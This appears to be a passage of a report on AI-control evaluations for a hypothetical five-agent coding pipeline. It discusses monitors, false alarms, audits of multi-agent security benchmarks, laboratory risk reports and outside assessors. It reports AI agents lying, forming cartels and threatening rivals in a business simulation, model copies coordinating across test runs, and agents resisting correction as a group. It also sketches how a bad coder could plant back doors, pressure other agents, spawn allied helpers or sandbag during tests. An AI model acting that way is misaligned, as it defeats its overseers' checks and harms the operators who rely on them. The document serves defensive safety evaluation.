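The lists agencies use today illustrate the problem with warning signs. One list that the Task Force reproduces includes privileged access after working hours, unauthorized use of privileges, and disabling the audit system. After-hours access tells us nothing about a coding model that runs all night. Attempts to use privileges it doesn't have are more informative, but Anthropic's honest agents have also exceeded their authority while trying to finish a task. Disabling the audit system is probably the best sign of the three, since few tasks would require it.

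The shop could start its own list by recording every alarm and its cause. If the coder requested extra permissions in 200 runs and investigators found an innocent reason each time, the request would be a poor sign on its own. The shop would also need to know how often compromised or misaligned coders make such requests, but it may have no confirmed cases to learn from.

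## How well do AI-control evaluations cover a single bad model?

If the shop has no confirmed case of a bad coder to learn from, it can stage one. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would still prevent harm if a model were working against its operators. Researchers have a model play the bad member on realistic tasks while the safeguards run as usual. They measure how often harm gets past the safeguards and how much useful work the system still does, since safeguards that blocked everything would prevent harm but leave the system useless. An alignment test instead measures whether a model tries to do harm.

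Because a control evaluation assumes the model has bad intentions, its result doesn't depend much on where those intentions came from. If the checkers stop a coder that is trying its hardest to release a back door, they should also stop one that planted text has hijacked or one that learned a bad goal in training, as long as neither is more skilled than the coder in the test. The method works best when other models watch a single distrusted model, as the shop's reviewer watches its coder.

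Control evaluations keep most other features of the pipeline fixed. The researchers decide in advance which model is bad, what permissions it has and which checkers they trust, so nobody has to discover these things during the test. Control research also usually studies a single agent in one run. Makins, Angelini and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent AI Control* that monitoring each agent separately catches less harmful work when several agents divide it among themselves.

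The table compares control evaluations with security benchmarks for multi-agent systems and with the system cards and risk reports that AI laboratories publish about their own models. System cards describe the tests on a new model, and risk reports assess how dangerous a laboratory's models are overall.

| Situation | Control evaluations | Multi-agent security benchmarks | System cards and risk reports |
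|---|---|---|---|
| A bad worker among honest ones | Yes, but usually one worker and its checkers | Yes, one of the most common settings | Partly, mostly one model at a time |
| A bad checker or orchestrator | Some distrust the checker; orchestrator unknown | Some, but little direct evidence about the control layer | Unknown |
| A member that misbehaves rarely | Partly: the chance of catching each attempt | Unknown | Partly, through monitoring of real use |
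| Changing membership | Usually not | 2 of 44, with limited changes | Unknown |
| False alarms at realistic base rates | Partly: the false-alarm rate, but not the base rate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Naming the right member | No, because the researchers choose the suspect | Rarely: 1 of the 20 with full records links events explicitly | Unknown |
| Recovery | Usually not | Less directly than prevention | Partly: response to incidents; tests of repair unknown |

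In a control evaluation, the model misbehaves far more often than a real one probably would, because the researchers need enough attempts to count. The shop can still use the result, because the average number of times a bad coder succeeds before it is caught is the same whether it tries once a day or once a year. If the shop's checkers catch 80% of attempts, the coder will succeed an average of 0.25 times before they first catch it (0.2 / 0.8). If they catch 20%, it will succeed an average of four times. These figures assume that the coder's attempts are equally hard to catch and independent of one another.

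The number of false alarms the shop handles before catching the coder depends on how often the coder misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 run out of 1,000 and the checkers wrongly flag 1% of honest runs. The shop would handle about 12 false alarms before catching it if recall is 80%, and about 50 if recall is 20%. A control evaluation can supply the recall and the false-alarm rate, but the shop has to estimate how often the coder misbehaves.

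### What 44 security evaluations tested

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, and the other two measure privacy without an explicit attacker. Sixteen of the 42 also test a defense. The remaining 26 can show that a pipeline is vulnerable but not whether a checker would have helped.

A bad member, the shop's main concern, is among the most common threats in these evaluations. Nearly all the evaluations describe how the members coordinate or who can communicate with whom. But many use synthetic tasks with predefined roles, and ten use deception games or negotiations. Such tests are easier to control than a working pipeline, but we may learn little from them about a coder that hides one bad line in an otherwise useful file.

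It is also often unclear whether the other members made any difference. Suppose an attack on the shop's five-member pipeline succeeds in 60% of runs. Interpreting that result requires knowing how often the attack succeeds when one model does the whole job. If that rate is also 60%, the shop has an ordinary problem with that model. If it is only 20%, working in a group has tripled the attack's success rate, and changing the connections between members might help.

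Of the 21 works for which this comparison would be informative, only six ran it. Other failures have no single-agent version, because collusion, for example, takes at least two members. In those cases researchers can keep the group and change one relationship, such as who receives whose messages. Yang and colleagues found a clear comparison of that kind in 12 of 36 works. (Some works belong to both groups.)

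Evaluations that report the same measure may calculate it differently. Thirteen of the works calculate an attack success rate. If one of five members misbehaves in every run, the rate is 20% when researchers count members and 100% when they count runs. Only 18 of the works report the exact number of members. Without that number, a reader can't judge how well a method identifies the bad one, since a random guess would be right 25% of the time in a group of four and 2% in a group of fifty.

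Only two of the 44 works allow members to start new members during a run, and only to a limited extent under a single administrator. Adding members can defeat any defense that relies on bad members being a minority. If the shop's coder is the only bad member and starts four helpers that share its goal, five of the nine members are now bad. The shop would need to decide whether helpers get a vote, and a benchmark with fixed membership can't test that rule.

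High scores also warrant caution. Some detectors of unusual message traffic may have benefited from traces of how researchers planted the faults, and some collusion probes mostly recognized the instruction to collude.

### What the laboratories test

System cards contain very little about groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples: basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. These findings don't cover any cards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published since, so the table lists several entries as unknown.

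In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training that made the model more resistant to hostile agents. When it removed that training from Claude Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. A multi-agent test can therefore expose a problem with a model's training, but this one did not test whether a colleague or checker would have identified the agent responsible, because the agents were competitors and none had the job of checking the others.

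Risk reports cover more of the shop's problem because they address safeguards as well as the model. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, three of which roughly match ways the shop's coder could go bad. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is unknown to it and affects them in all contexts. It expects little harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and it considers the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment low. None of the eight claims is specifically about a model that follows text planted by an outsider.

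Anthropic says its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that depends on context, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. One possible reason is that pervasive misalignment could also affect AI checkers that run on the same model. Both estimates cover only catastrophic harm. A coder that leaks the addresses of 50,000 customers could ruin the shop without coming close to the kind of harm in the report. Most of the argument also concerns Anthropic's use of its own models, not the shop's use of them.

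The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may have helped to find errors, but Claude has the same weakness as any checker that judges a model like itself.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The commentary also describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier, in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. A control evaluation might not reveal such a gap, because researchers make sure the safeguards are running during the test. If a checker catches 95% of bad actions in a test but covers only 80% of the pipeline's runs, it will catch at most 76% of bad actions in practice, and fewer if a bad model can choose to act in the uncovered runs.

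Anthropic has since tried to improve its coverage. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's offline monitoring, which examines activity after it happens, to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### METR's review

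METR, an outside organization, checked some of these arguments in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

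In its review, METR also judged the monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. An operator who relied on the published version could therefore trust the checkers too much.

If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, the conclusion that they are safe will become less reliable as they improve. A reviewer that stops every back door from the shop's current coder may miss those from next year's, even if the new coder is no more likely to insert one. The shop would need to repeat its control evaluation whenever it upgrades a model.

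Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Company-wide assessment is also closer to what is needed for a pipeline, because a test of the coder before release can't cover the reviewer that the shop will pair it with, or whether anyone will respond to the reviewer's alarms.

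### What embedded assessors will examine

Since September 2026, laboratories have promised to let outside assessors see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but, unlike in the August review, can't veto the reports. The company is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

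OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for the three organizations other than Transluce.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | What the shop could learn |
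|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether they try it in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Whether reading a coder's reasoning is a good way to catch it |
| Goodfire | The models' internals during training | Whether internal activity can reveal a bad goal before release |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also how well its monitors work | How much existing tests and monitors miss |
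| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | How much a good test result is worth |

METR's assessment of OpenAI's monitors comes closest to a control evaluation, but the agreement on it is still preliminary. METR's other assessment will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and METR will set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selects. This assessment could cover training in which agents work together, which OpenAI suspects played a part in the Hugging Face incident. Interactions between agents aren't among the four areas that Apollo Research lists, and Transluce doesn't single them out. An assessor might still come across these interactions, but a pipeline operator can't count on that happening.

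Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. The Hugging Face incident happened well before the models involved were ready for release, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model. For example, a company's monitors may not cover every use, or its staff may respond badly to a warning.

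OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the access is narrower than promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

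The restrictions also limit what other people can learn. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Both can explain publicly how such restrictions affected their conclusions, which should help readers tell whether they looked for a problem and found none or were unable to look.

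None of this evidence is likely to help the shop soon. The Transluce pilot begins in early December 2026 and lasts six weeks, and Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI.

### Can a single-agent test still limit the harm?

A single-agent test is still useful to the shop despite the gaps in the table. If only the coder is bad, the harm it can do depends on its skills, its permissions and the safeguards around it, and one test can cover all three. Suppose the coder tries to get a back door released in each of 150 test runs and the checkers stop it every time. The checkers then probably miss fewer than 2% of attempts. If the coder makes one attempt in every 1,000 real runs, fewer than about 2 runs in 100,000 should end with a back door on the website.

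The shop can extend this to the whole pipeline by testing each member in turn. It has to test all five, because good results for the coder don't show how often a bad reviewer would succeed. If the limits are 2% for the coder, 15% for the planner and lower than 15% for everyone else, no single bad member should succeed in more than 15% of its attempts. The shop doesn't have to add the five limits together as long as only one member is bad at a time.

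For the limit to hold, the coder in the test must be able to do everything it could do in the pipeline, including getting other members to act at its request. The coder has no credentials for the live servers, but it can tell the deployer that a release is urgent. If the researchers replace the deployer with a simple script that ignores such messages, the test will underestimate the danger. The inference is strongest for limits that software enforces. If no member the coder can reach has or can get access to the payroll database, the coder can't read it by persuading them.

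The checkers must also be as sound in deployment as in the test. The test did not measure what happens when a web page compromises both the coder and the reviewer, or when both learned the same bad goal in training.

The coder in the test must also try at least as hard and as skillfully as a real bad coder would. A misaligned model might deliberately do badly when researchers ask it to play the attacker. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its risk report, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

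The risk also depends on what the shop does after a failed attempt. If it removes the coder the first time the checkers catch it, a coder with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 2% chance of ever succeeding. If the shop just blocks the action and lets the coder try again, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 87%. The shop therefore needs to count blocks and investigate before there are many.

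The limit no longer applies once several members work together. Anderson accepts that a single-agent test might, in theory, bring out the same bad behavior in one agent, but argues that it can't show how a larger group would develop or what the group could do. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organizations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have also shown that agents can accept correction individually yet resist it as a group.

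Researchers may not notice that a test has stopped being a single-agent test. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs. Anyone could have mistaken those runs for independent ones. Before the shop treats 150 tests as 150 separate pieces of evidence, it should check that the copies of its coder can't communicate or leave files for one another.

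The shop could check whether the inference holds for its own pipeline by running the comparison that most of the audited works left out. It would test the bad coder 100 times with only its checkers and 100 times in the full pipeline, with the same tasks and permissions. If 1 back door gets through in the first set and 12 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the limit from the checkers-only test is too low. The shop could then disconnect one pair of members at a time to find out which connection the coder was using.
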